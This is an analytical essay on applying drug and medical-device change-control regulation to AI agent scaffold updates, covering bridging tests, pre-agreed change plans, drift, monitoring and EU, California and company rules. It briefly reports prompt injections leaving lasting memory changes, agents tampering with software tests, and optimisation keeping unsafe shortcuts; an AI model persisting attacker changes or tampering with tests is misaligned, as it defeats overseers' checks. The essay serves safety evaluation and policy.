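The FDA's *M9 Biopharmaceutics Classification System-Based Biowaivers* (2021) allows laboratory dissolution data to replace a human bioequivalence study only for drugs that dissolve easily, and never for drugs with a narrow therapeutic range. The review *In Vitro Dissolution and in Silico Modeling Shortcuts in Bioequivalence Testing* supports this caution, reporting that among drugs that dissolve poorly but cross the gut wall well, products with similar dissolution profiles had only a 61% probability of being bioequivalent.

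For tablets that release a drug slowly, a company can use a dissolution test instead of a study in people if it first shows that the test predicts blood levels. The FDA's *Extended Release Oral Dosage Forms* (1997) explains how. The company makes at least two, and preferably three or more, versions of the tablet that release the drug at clearly different speeds. It measures how each version dissolves and what blood levels it produces in people, then fits a mathematical model that predicts the blood levels from the dissolution measurements. The model's average error must be no more than 10%, and its error for any single version no more than 15%. If the result is unclear, or if the drug's effective dose is close to a harmful one, the model must also predict the blood levels produced by a version that the company didn't use to build it.

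The permission doesn't cover a tablet that releases the drug by a different mechanism. The FDA also rejects evidence that only ranks the versions correctly, such as showing that the fastest-dissolving version produces the highest blood level. *Development of In Vitro–In Vivo Correlation for Upadacitinib Extended-Release Tablet Formulation* describes a laboratory test that met the criteria and can replace human studies of later changes to the tablet, but only within the range of release speeds that the researchers tested.

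No published study appears to have done the equivalent for AI, by showing that a cheap test predicts the result of a full safety evaluation across several scaffolds within a stated error. The existing candidates fall short in different ways:

- **Refusals in chat** are cheap to measure but, as Gupta and colleagues found, don't reliably predict behaviour with tools.
- **Scores from another scaffold** predicted the order of models better than their actual results in Ndzomga's study, as Starace summarises it. This is the kind of evidence that the FDA rejects, and for a good reason. Knowing that one system is safer than another doesn't show that either is below the limit.
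- **Signals inside the model**, such as the one that Pan and colleagues measured in small models, come closest to a blood test. But they did not use it to predict unsafe rates in new scaffolds.
- **Ordinary benchmarks** are the easiest to run, and the EU's Code of Practice uses a benchmark comparison for a related purpose. But a general benchmark may miss the effect that matters, just as ICH Q5E warns that routine release tests may miss a change in a protein.

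There may be no single measure that works for every scaffold change. A tablet's ingredients mostly act through one quantity, but a scaffold can change what information the model has, what it can do, how long it works and how it interprets its instructions. A test that predicts the effect of a new prompt might not predict the effect of a larger token budget, so companies might need a different cheap test for each kind of change.

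The FDA's method would still be a good way to look for a short test that predicts the result of a full evaluation. Suppose a company updates its agent's prompts every week and wants to replace the full evaluation with a ten-minute test. It could choose three existing scaffolds with clearly different unsafe rates, say 3%, 8% and 15%, and run both tests on each. It would then use the short test to predict the full result for a fourth scaffold. If the prediction was 8% and the full evaluation measured 9%, the error would be 11% of the measured rate, which the FDA would call inconclusive.

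The full evaluations would have to be large for such a comparison to be informative. At a true rate of 9%, it takes about 1,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate. Four scaffolds would need at least 4,000 runs, and the company would probably have to start again with each new model. That may still be worthwhile for a product whose scaffold changes every week. Drug companies also took years to adopt prediction models. A 1987 workshop concluded that the science did not yet allow consistently useful predictions for slow-release products. In the FDA's surveys, 9 of 60 applications for such products from 1982 to 1992 included a prediction model, compared with 9 of 12 in the year to October 1995.

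Until someone validates a quicker substitute, a bridging test for AI has to measure the harmful behaviour itself, using fewer or better-chosen tasks. A quick test of something else can reveal a problem, but passing it is not evidence that the old safety result still applies.

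## Changes agreed in advance, and small changes that add up

A company that updates its scaffold as often as Anthropic updates Claude Code could not wait a week for a safety review of each release. Regulators have a partial answer, which is to review a plan for foreseeable changes once and then let the company carry it out.

### Agreeing on the test first

Under ICH Q12, a drug company that expects to move production to another factory in two years can write a post-approval change management protocol, which describes the change, its risks, the tests the company will run and the results that count as a pass. The regulator approves the protocol before the move. If the changed product passes the tests, the company can usually report the move in a category one step lower than normal, according to *Post-Approval Change Management*. If the product fails, the company can't use the protocol for that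 move. EFPIA (2020), the trade body for Europe's drug industry, dates the idea to 2003 in the United States and 2010 in the EU.

The main advantage is that the company sets the pass mark before it has any results or a launch date to protect.

Medical devices that contain AI are a closer match for scaffolds, because their makers expect to keep updating them. Device regulation traditionally assumes that a product will stay largely the same after approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan. Its detailed advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still recommends the same three parts:

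- A description of the changes lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will come, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- A protocol sets out the data, the tests, the pass marks and the way the company will release the update and inform users.
- An impact assessment covers the risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they do in total.

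If a change fails its test, the company records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Loosening the plan generally requires a new application. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it.

The guidance illustrates the limits with invented devices. One monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it detects real emergencies nearly as well as the original device did. After retraining, the model can also predict emergencies. The company can't add prediction to the device's approved uses without a new application, because the plan has no test for it. A scaffold update can also add an unplanned ability, but that ability matters even if the company doesn't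 advertise it, because users get it anyway.

In another example, a planned change to a ventilator program also requires a new application, because the company has to evaluate the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. An AI company that replaces the judge or the task list partway through a plan should likewise treat the plan as broken.

### One real update, and how many companies have plans

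Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the program's plan for changes agreed in advance. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. It had to match the originally authorised version to within 10 percentage points on the same 300 patients, and meet the same minimum standards.

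The new version detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the update passed. The test was fairly lenient, because a 10-point loss would have meant missing about a quarter of the cases the original found. In 29 patients without a lung capacity measurement, the new version ran the old one, so their results could not differ. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker.

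Few AI devices have such plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Use is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, but 22 of them were cleared in 2025, so the plans have a short record. The devices' public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or state what drop in performance would trigger retraining, so outsiders can't check these parts of the plans, which matter most after release.

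### A plan for a scaffold

Take the invented coding agent again, which the company evaluated on up to 2 million tokens. Its limits are 8 of 40 intrusion tasks solved and a 5% rate of tampering with software tests. A plan for its routine updates might look like this:

| Part | Permitted range | Test | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any rewording that leaves the rules on permissions and tampering as they are | 600 coding tasks of the same mix as the original 300, and the 40 intrusion tasks | More than 20 cases of tampering, or 4 intrusion tasks solved |
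| Tools | New versions of existing tools, and new tools that only read files in the project | The same, plus 60 attempts to delete files outside the project | The same, or one deletion without approval |
| Token limit | Up to 4 million per task | The same as for tools, run at the new limit | The same as for tools |
| Shortening of long histories | Any method that keeps the user's restrictions word for word | The same as for the prompt, plus 100 long sessions that begin with a restriction | The same as for the prompt, or one session in which the restriction disappears |
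| Anything else | None | Outside the plan | The company sorts the change afresh |

The pass marks are calculated from the limits. Finding at most 20 cases of tampering in 600 runs rules out a true rate of 5% with 95% confidence. A score of three out of 40 on the intrusion tasks is the highest that rules out a 20% success rate, and 60 attempts without a deletion rule out a 5% failure rate.

A weekly test also needs enough runs that it rarely blocks harmless updates. An agent with a true rate of 2% would fail the earlier test of 300 runs, with at most 8 cases allowed, about 15% of the time, which means about eight false alarms a year. With 600 runs, the failure rate falls to about 1%, or one false alarm every two years.

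Before the plan starts, the company should test the agent at the edge of the permitted range, with 4 million tokens, every permitted tool and prompts tuned for the intrusion tasks. This also tests the changes in combination. If the agent stays below its limits there, the weekly tests only need to check for anything unexpected.

Repeated testing creates two problems. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing any one test, but up to a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests. A team that keeps resubmitting a failed update with trivial edits will eventually get it through, so the plan should require the team to find the cause of the failure before resubmitting. Engineers also learn which tasks are in the test and start to write prompts that suit those tasks. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will prevent this. An AI company could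 hide the tasks from the scaffold team and replace some every month.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a company allows each release to be at most 2 percentage points less safe than the one before. It makes ten releases, each 1.5 points less safe than the last. All ten pass, and the product ends up 15 points less safe than the version the company evaluated. If the company had compared each release with the evaluated version, the second would have failed, because it was 3 points less safe.

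Under SUPAC-IR, the FDA's guidance on changes to tablets, companies measure every change from the approved recipe, so a series of small changes can't add up to a large one that still counts as minor. Suppose a company raises the filler in a tablet from 60% to 64%, then to 68% and then to 72%. Each step is within the 5% limit for a minor change compared with the previous recipe. But the second step brings the total change from the approved recipe to 8 percentage points, which is a Level 2 change, and the third brings it to 12, which is a Level 3 change.

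ICH Q5E, the guideline for proteins, sets no fixed percentages and relies on evidence instead. Manufacturers should check historical data for signs of "drift" after one change or a series of changes. The European Medicines Agency's text also suggests using the material from the main clinical trials as a reference point for later comparisons. For an AI company, the equivalent is a working copy of the evaluated scaffold.

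Ten losses in a row is a pessimistic example. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt by 1.5 points, the total after ten would typically be about 4.7 points (1.5 × √10) in either direction. But the changes aren't random, because engineers keep the ones that make the product faster or more useful. Some of those also make it less safe, as the skill files did in Li, Choe and colleagues' office simulation.

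A proper equivalence test slows the drift but doesn't stop it. At an unsafe rate of 5%, a one-sided test with a 2-point margin takes about 1,500 runs of each system. A change that adds 1.5 points to the unsafe rate would pass this test about 15% of the time, but one that adds half a point would pass about 59% of the time. A company that tried a half-point change every week, always comparing it with the previous release, could add about 15 points in a year if the test stayed equally precise.

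There is little evidence on how much real scaffolds drift. The 35 releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied suggest that coding ability can stay flat for a long time. But token use grew steadily, and comparing each release only with the previous one might never have flagged that growth. The study did not measure safety behaviour.

The FDA recommends comparing an updated AI device with both the original and the latest version. Each comparison can reveal a problem that the other doesn't. Suppose earlier updates reduced an agent's unsafe rate from 5% to 2%, and a new one raises it back to 5%. The agent is no worse than the original, but comparing it with the latest version shows that the company has lost all of its improvement and should want to know why.

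The original version remains the baseline until a new review. US law applies this rule to medical devices, even when a company compares its device with a rival's. A company can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under the plan. It can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application. An AI company could likewise reset its baseline only when it repeats the full evaluation. It may have to do so anyway after a year or two, when the old scaffold no longer runs because the services it depends on have changed.

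### Scaffolds that change between releases

Some agents change their own scaffolds while they work, for example by saving a note about a user's preferences or writing a script to reuse for a recurring job. After a month, two customers who installed the same release may have agents with different memories and skills. The reference configuration then describes only the agents as they were first installed.

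These changes can also come from an attacker. In HarnessRisk, the attacker's influence stayed in the agent's memory, settings or another lasting part of the scaffold in 4.0% to 23.9% of runs, depending on the model and scaffold. With GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, attacks succeeded in 12.6% of runs but left lasting changes in 18.8%, so at least some failed attacks still changed the agent. Bai and colleagues reset everything before each run, so their results don't show what effect those changes would have had later.

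Other systems improve a scaffold automatically by proposing edits to the prompts or code, scoring each version on a set of tasks, keeping the best and repeating. The open-source library DSPy does this for prompts. In one night, such a search can make the equivalent of hundreds of small releases, all selected for the same score. If an unsafe shortcut raises that score, the system will tend to keep it.

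The winning score is also partly luck. If 50 versions each have a true success rate of 50% and the program tests each on 100 separately drawn tasks, the best will score about 61% on average. Adding a safety test to the score would help steer the search, but picking the top scorer would inflate the safety result in the same way, so the company needs safety tasks that the program has never used.

The FDA leaves open the possibility that limits on what may change could replace a fixed configuration for devices. It will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that companies set boundaries on them. However, an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

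For scaffolds, the answer depends on the kind of result:

- Limits work best for safeguards. If code outside the agent's reach blocks every payment above $100, it does so whatever the agent has written in its memory. The agent must not be able to edit that code or the settings it reads.
- They can work for a finding that the model could not do something, if the evaluators test the most capable scaffold that the limits allow. They could give the agent skills written by experts, or run an automatic search on the dangerous tasks themselves. If the agent still fails, the skills it writes during ordinary work are unlikely to change the finding.
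- They work poorly for rates of unsafe behaviour, which depend on what the model reads. A limit of 50 saved notes says nothing about their contents, and one bad note may be enough.

To test behaviour, the company can copy agents after a day, a week and a month of use, with users' consent, and run the same safety tasks on each copy. If the rate of unsafe behaviour rises with age, the company can clear the memory regularly or require a person to approve new skills. Clearing the memory has a drawback, since Sun and colleagues found that agents were less safe at the start of a session than after some ordinary work.

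### Monitoring after release

Someone will eventually log a change without running the test it needed. Monitoring can reveal the mistake if the resulting harm is common and visible. It works best when the company gives the new scaffold to a random 5% of users and compares them with everyone else over the same days. A random split would have made the pattern in the Claude Code complaints easier to see.

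Rare harms take much longer to detect. Suppose an update doubles a harm from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 2 in 10,000, and reviewers check 1,000 tasks a day. They would expect one case every ten days before the update and one every five days after it. They would need to watch for about 90 days to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. If the product handles a million tasks a day, the update could harm about 9,000 more people in that time, assuming each harmful task affects one person.

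Medicine has seen similar delays. Eprex syringes with uncoated stoppers were still on the market more than three years after the change of stabiliser. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the rest came later. The study covered recalls for any reason, not just those that followed an update.

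The company can spot an increase in harmful actions sooner by counting near misses. If an approval step blocks 50 attempted deletions for every one that gets through, a rise in attempts will be visible much earlier than a rise in completed deletions. The company can also check whether it sorts changes correctly by running the bridging test on a random sample of those it marked "log only". If 20 such changes all pass, up to about 14% of the "log only" decisions could still be wrong.

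Monitoring can't detect a harm that doesn't appear in the logs, such as a thief using a leaked password elsewhere. It's also the wrong check for harms so serious that even one case is unacceptable. For example, a company shouldn't rely on it to learn whether a new scaffold makes a model useful for building a biological weapon.

Finding a problem helps only if the company can undo the change. The FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. If the scaffold has memory, restoring the old code may not be enough, because notes and skills saved under the faulty version will remain. The company also needs dated copies of the scaffold's notes and skills.

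Some safety researchers have proposed linking monitoring to the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a continuously updated ("dynamic") safety case, each claim links to its evidence and to measurements with set thresholds. For example, the claim "the agent rarely tampers with tests" might depend on the system prompt. Software could flag that claim for review if someone edited the prompt or if tampering in real use rose above its threshold. But software can only check links that someone has recorded. If nobody recorded that the claim also depends on how the scaffold shortens long histories, the safety case will still look up to date after the shortening method changes.

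## What AI rules and company policies require when the scaffold changes

The European Union's rules for advanced AI models list extra tools and more computing power as reasons to reassess a model after its release. The rules come from the AI Act, which puts special duties on companies whose models could pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the AI Office's Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

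The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show that they meet them another way. The Commission enforces these duties, including with fines, from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

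### Whether a scaffold change counts

The Code's safety chapter covers models rather than the AI systems built around them, but under its opening principles companies should still consider the software around the model and the computing power available while it runs, as far as they can foresee these. In the glossary, one model can have many versions, including versions "with access to different tools" or with different safeguards. The company has to assess the most advanced, the least protected and the most widely used versions together.

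Giving a model a browser therefore clearly creates a new version. Rewording its system prompt may not, because the glossary's examples of different versions don't include prompts. But the company must include the system prompt in its report to the AI Office, so the Office can at least compare prompts from one report to the next.

The Code is limited to systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause. Every company must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations. Companies must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. An update that makes an agent delete one customer's emails would probably not count as a systemic risk. Most of the behavioural changes researchers have measured in scaffold experiments,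 such as increased sycophancy, fall outside the Code unless they are severe and widespread.

### When the company must reassess

Before releasing a model, a company that follows the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify accepting the model's risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires an update if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The AI Office's text gives these examples of such grounds:

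- One of the conditions stated in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, and inference compute is the computing power it uses while running.
- People use the model, or build it into AI systems, in materially different ways.
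- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong, for example because better testing methods now exist.

If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, such as when it learns what another company has built with its model, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company must get the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

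New tools and extra computing power don't trigger Measure 7.6 automatically, because the company first decides whether the change is material. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical coding agent has signed the Code and wants to add web access and five sub-agents. The Code mentions both kinds of change. But the agent solved only 1 of 40 intrusion tasks, and the company's limit is 8, so the company could argue that its justification still holds and release the update without a new assessment.

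That argument would be much harder to make if the Model Report had stated that the justification holds only up to 2 million tokens per task and without internet access. The conditions required by Measure 7.2 can therefore serve the same purpose as a drug maker's established conditions, which record in advance what the evidence depends on. But the Code doesn't specify how detailed they must be. If a company writes only "a substantial increase in capabilities", whether a given change invalidates the justification remains undecided until the next launch.

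The Code also requires a company to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Each update includes a log of what changed and why. The deadline gives some protection against drift, although a product with weekly releases could have about 26 of them between reports.

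### Reusing earlier evidence

Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations between full assessments, at "trigger points" that the company chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The Code suggests basing these points on factors such as time, user access, inference compute or affordances. The lighter evaluations can be automated and needn't meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. Depending on the results, the company may have to look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

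In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds protections and starts again. It doesn't have to duplicate parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so the maker of the coding agent could repeat its intrusion test and keep its result on finding flaws in source code. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the Code gives no criteria for deciding which parts are still appropriate.

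Companies have good reason to want to reuse evidence. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, so a company that releases weekly can't complete a new evaluation before each release.

A company can reduce later work by testing a stronger scaffold at the start. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could manage. The elicitation must also match the model's expected use, including planned uses, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". If the first evaluation covers the browser and token limit planned for next spring, the company will already have tested those changes when it makes them.

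The company must also leave a safety margin when it decides that a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin should allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. These are the main reasons for wanting a margin when the scaffold changes. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure.

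### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a company treat a model as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for a particular risk. This is the closest rule in AI regulation to the drug regulators' idea of comparability. Because the glossary treats each comparison as one between single versions, the rule can apply to the same model before and after a scaffold change.

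The company has to meet three conditions. It must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new version must score no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on light benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. A version that qualifies doesn't need tests by independent outsiders, six-monthly updates or a published summary of its report.

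The benchmarks measure only capability, which is a serious weakness when the scaffold changes. GLM-5.2, for example, did its ordinary tasks reliably in all three of Bai and colleagues' scaffolds, but prompt injections succeeded far more often in one than in another. A capability benchmark could easily have missed that difference. The condition about known differences might cover it, but only if someone had already measured the difference or could have foreseen it.

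The phrase "negligible margin of error" is also imprecise. The Code requires companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which should stop them from relying on a tiny benchmark. But it only permits, and doesn't require, choosing an equivalence margin before the test and showing that the whole confidence interval falls inside it.

The rule does more to stop a company from moving its baseline a little with each release. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have the model's report, so a version that qualified only by comparison apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. As an exception, models already on the market when the Code came out can serve as references without a full assessment if the company knows them well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

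If a model can no longer serve as a reference, perhaps because someone discovers a danger in it, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

### When another company builds the scaffold

Many scaffolds come from companies that did not train the model inside them. Under the AI Act, such a company takes on the duties of a model provider only if its modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original computing power for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

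A scaffold uses no training compute, so by this measure a company could use one to double a model's success rate at breaking into networks without becoming responsible for the model.

The Commission chose the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The same could be true of an unusual scaffold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that criteria other than training compute could count, and that the guidelines don't say whether several small modifications are added together when applying the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says its approach may change, so a future case could extend the rule to scaffolds. For now, the Commission says that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional circumstances.

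The duty to reassess therefore stays with the original provider, who may not know what has changed. Measure 7.6 counts new integrations into AI systems as possible grounds for an update, but the provider must first learn of them. Elsewhere the Code limits duties about other companies' systems to what the provider is aware of. If a startup builds a powerful hacking scaffold around someone else's model, the Code doesn't require the startup to tell anyone, since it binds only its signatories. A provider could partly close this gap with contracts that require large customers to report new kinds of tools or much higher token limits.

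When a company builds a scaffold around its own model, responsibility is clearer. The company keeps its duties for the model and takes on any duties for the finished system.

The Act has a separate rule for finished systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider completes a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the term covers any change that may affect compliance, such as a change of "operating system or software architecture", and any change of intended purpose. Moving from one agent to a team of sub-agents seems to be a change of software architecture.

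The Act's definition of a substantial change, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned for in the first assessment. Under *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, changes to systems that keep learning after release likewise don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. An agent that writes its own skills might qualify. This treatment of planned changes resembles the FDA's plan for AI devices, although the Act has much less detail on what such a plan should contain.

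A company that changes the scaffold of a high-risk AI system can become responsible for the system. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy explains that anyone may take on the provider's duties if they substantially modify a high-risk system, put their own name on it, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that rebuilds the scaffold of a loan assessment agent it bought could take on these duties.

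Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 2 December 2027 as the proposed start date of these duties for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. The dates were part of a package of amendments that became the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026. General coding agents and chatbots mostly aren't high-risk systems, so a company that changes only their scaffold may fall under neither the model rule nor the system rule.

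### California's rule

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

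The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework and explain in it how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The developer must follow this framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This resembles a change plan agreed in advance, except that no one else has to approve it. A developer could write that any new tool with internet access counts as a relevant change, and the state could then hold the developer to that. The developer could instead count only further training, which would exclude scaffold changes altogether. Because the framework is public, outsiders can at least see which the developer chose.

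### Company policies

AI companies also set triggers in their own safety policies. They revise these policies often, so anyone relying on one should check which version was in force when the scaffold changed.

Among the 2025 versions, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the most explicit about scaffolds. Its April 2025 text covered agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, even if OpenAI uses them only internally. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if they mean the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Like Measure 7.6, this second condition depends on whether the old evidence still supports the decision, and the company makes that judgement.

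Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a further assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Because this trigger depends on what the model can do, a scaffold that adds a capability could meet it, but one that only makes the model less careful would not.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set numerical thresholds for reassessing a model until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no good measure of their effect.

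Re-evaluating on a fixed schedule is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising that a scaffold change is important, so it also works for an accidental edit or a long series of small ones. However, it would have been far too slow to catch the prompt change that altered Grok's behaviour for 16 hours.

### Product system cards

Companies sometimes, but not always, treat a new product as a reason for new tests. OpenAI published a separate system card for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, three months after the one for o3. The company treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it had not assigned to o3, and added the safeguards that go with that level. OpenAI described this as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm.

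The agent's model belonged to the o3 family but had received further training, so more than the scaffold had changed. The card is still a useful precedent because OpenAI evaluated the model together with the product's browser, terminal and confirmation steps. By contrast, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Pro as a setting on a model it had already tested, and released it in March 2026 without publishing separate safety evaluations for it. OpenAI's practice thus seems to depend partly on whether it regards a change as a new product, which is a poor guide to risk.

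Access programmes raise a similar problem. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have mostly covered standard public releases and have covered other settings, such as programmes for trusted users, less consistently. If a company switches off a biology filter for approved researchers, the researchers are using a different configuration from the public one, even though the model has the same name.

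### METR's argument from an earlier evaluation

The evaluation group METR gave one of the clearest public examples of extending an old safety finding in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025. This case involved a new model, but the same reasoning would work when only the scaffold changes.

METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI research ten times faster or let a model survive and spread on its own. It then argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small step from GPT-5, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". If that was right, the earlier conclusion still applied to the new model.

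METR also measured the new model to check this. Its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was about 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then projected OpenAI's progress on pessimistic assumptions and got a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would not be enough for either danger.

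The scaffold could have undermined this reasoning, so METR tested two others. It estimated a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. A simple scaffold that automatically condensed long histories also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. METR treated these results as preliminary because it could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. It also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

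This is a good pattern for a bridging argument. METR named the earlier finding, said what had to stay the same, took a new measurement, checked for a better scaffold and compared the result with a distant threshold. It also limited the conclusion to the six months its projection covered, assuming no sudden breakthrough.

The weakest part is the claim that nothing important had changed. METR didn't define "risk-critical", and it relied on OpenAI for much of its information. OpenAI told METR, for instance, that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR says it did not independently verify these statements. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also reviewed and approved the report. A regulator that accepted such an argument would want the power to inspect the internal tools itself.

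### Compared with the rules for drugs

Most of these rules depend on a word such as "material", "significant" or "substantial". SUPAC-IR, the FDA's guidance on changes to tablets, uses similar words in its definitions but attaches percentages, tests and filing routes to them.

| Rule | What calls for new evidence | Numbers in the rule | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPAC-IR | Listed changes to ingredients, site, batch size or process | Size limits for each level and pass marks for tests | Every listed change, at least once a year |
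| Code, Measure 7.6 | A change that materially undermines the safety justification | A six-month deadline for the most capable models | Updated reports, and other records on request |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that may affect compliance or alters the purpose | None | Depends on the type of system |
| SB 53 | A "substantially modified" model | None for modifications | The developer's published framework and reports |

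There is a good case for leaving AI companies this flexibility. Nobody has the experience with prompts or tools that the FDA had with fillers, so a numerical limit set today would be arbitrary, and companies would soon learn to design changes that stay just below it. A fixed list of parts would also go out of date. One written five years ago would hardly have mentioned sub-agents or skill files.

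Measure 7.6 also has an advantage over a table of percentages, because it ties the duty to the decision that the evidence supports. The same new tool can be immaterial for a model far below a dangerous threshold but material for one close to it. SUPAC-IR needs a separate list of sensitive drugs to make this kind of distinction. ICH Q5E, the guideline for complex proteins and the closer parallel to AI, has no percentages either.

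Q5E expects a manufacturer to compare the product before and after a change, using criteria set in advance, but most AI rules let a company skip the comparison if it judges the change immaterial. The people making that judgement usually want to release the product. They can also be wrong in good faith, as Anthropic was about its request for shorter answers in Claude Code. If a company wrongly decides that a change is immaterial, it produces no updated report for the regulator to question.

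Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the related criticism that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. GovAI likewise finds that the EU rules give companies considerable discretion over biological risk evaluations, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make the results hard to compare.

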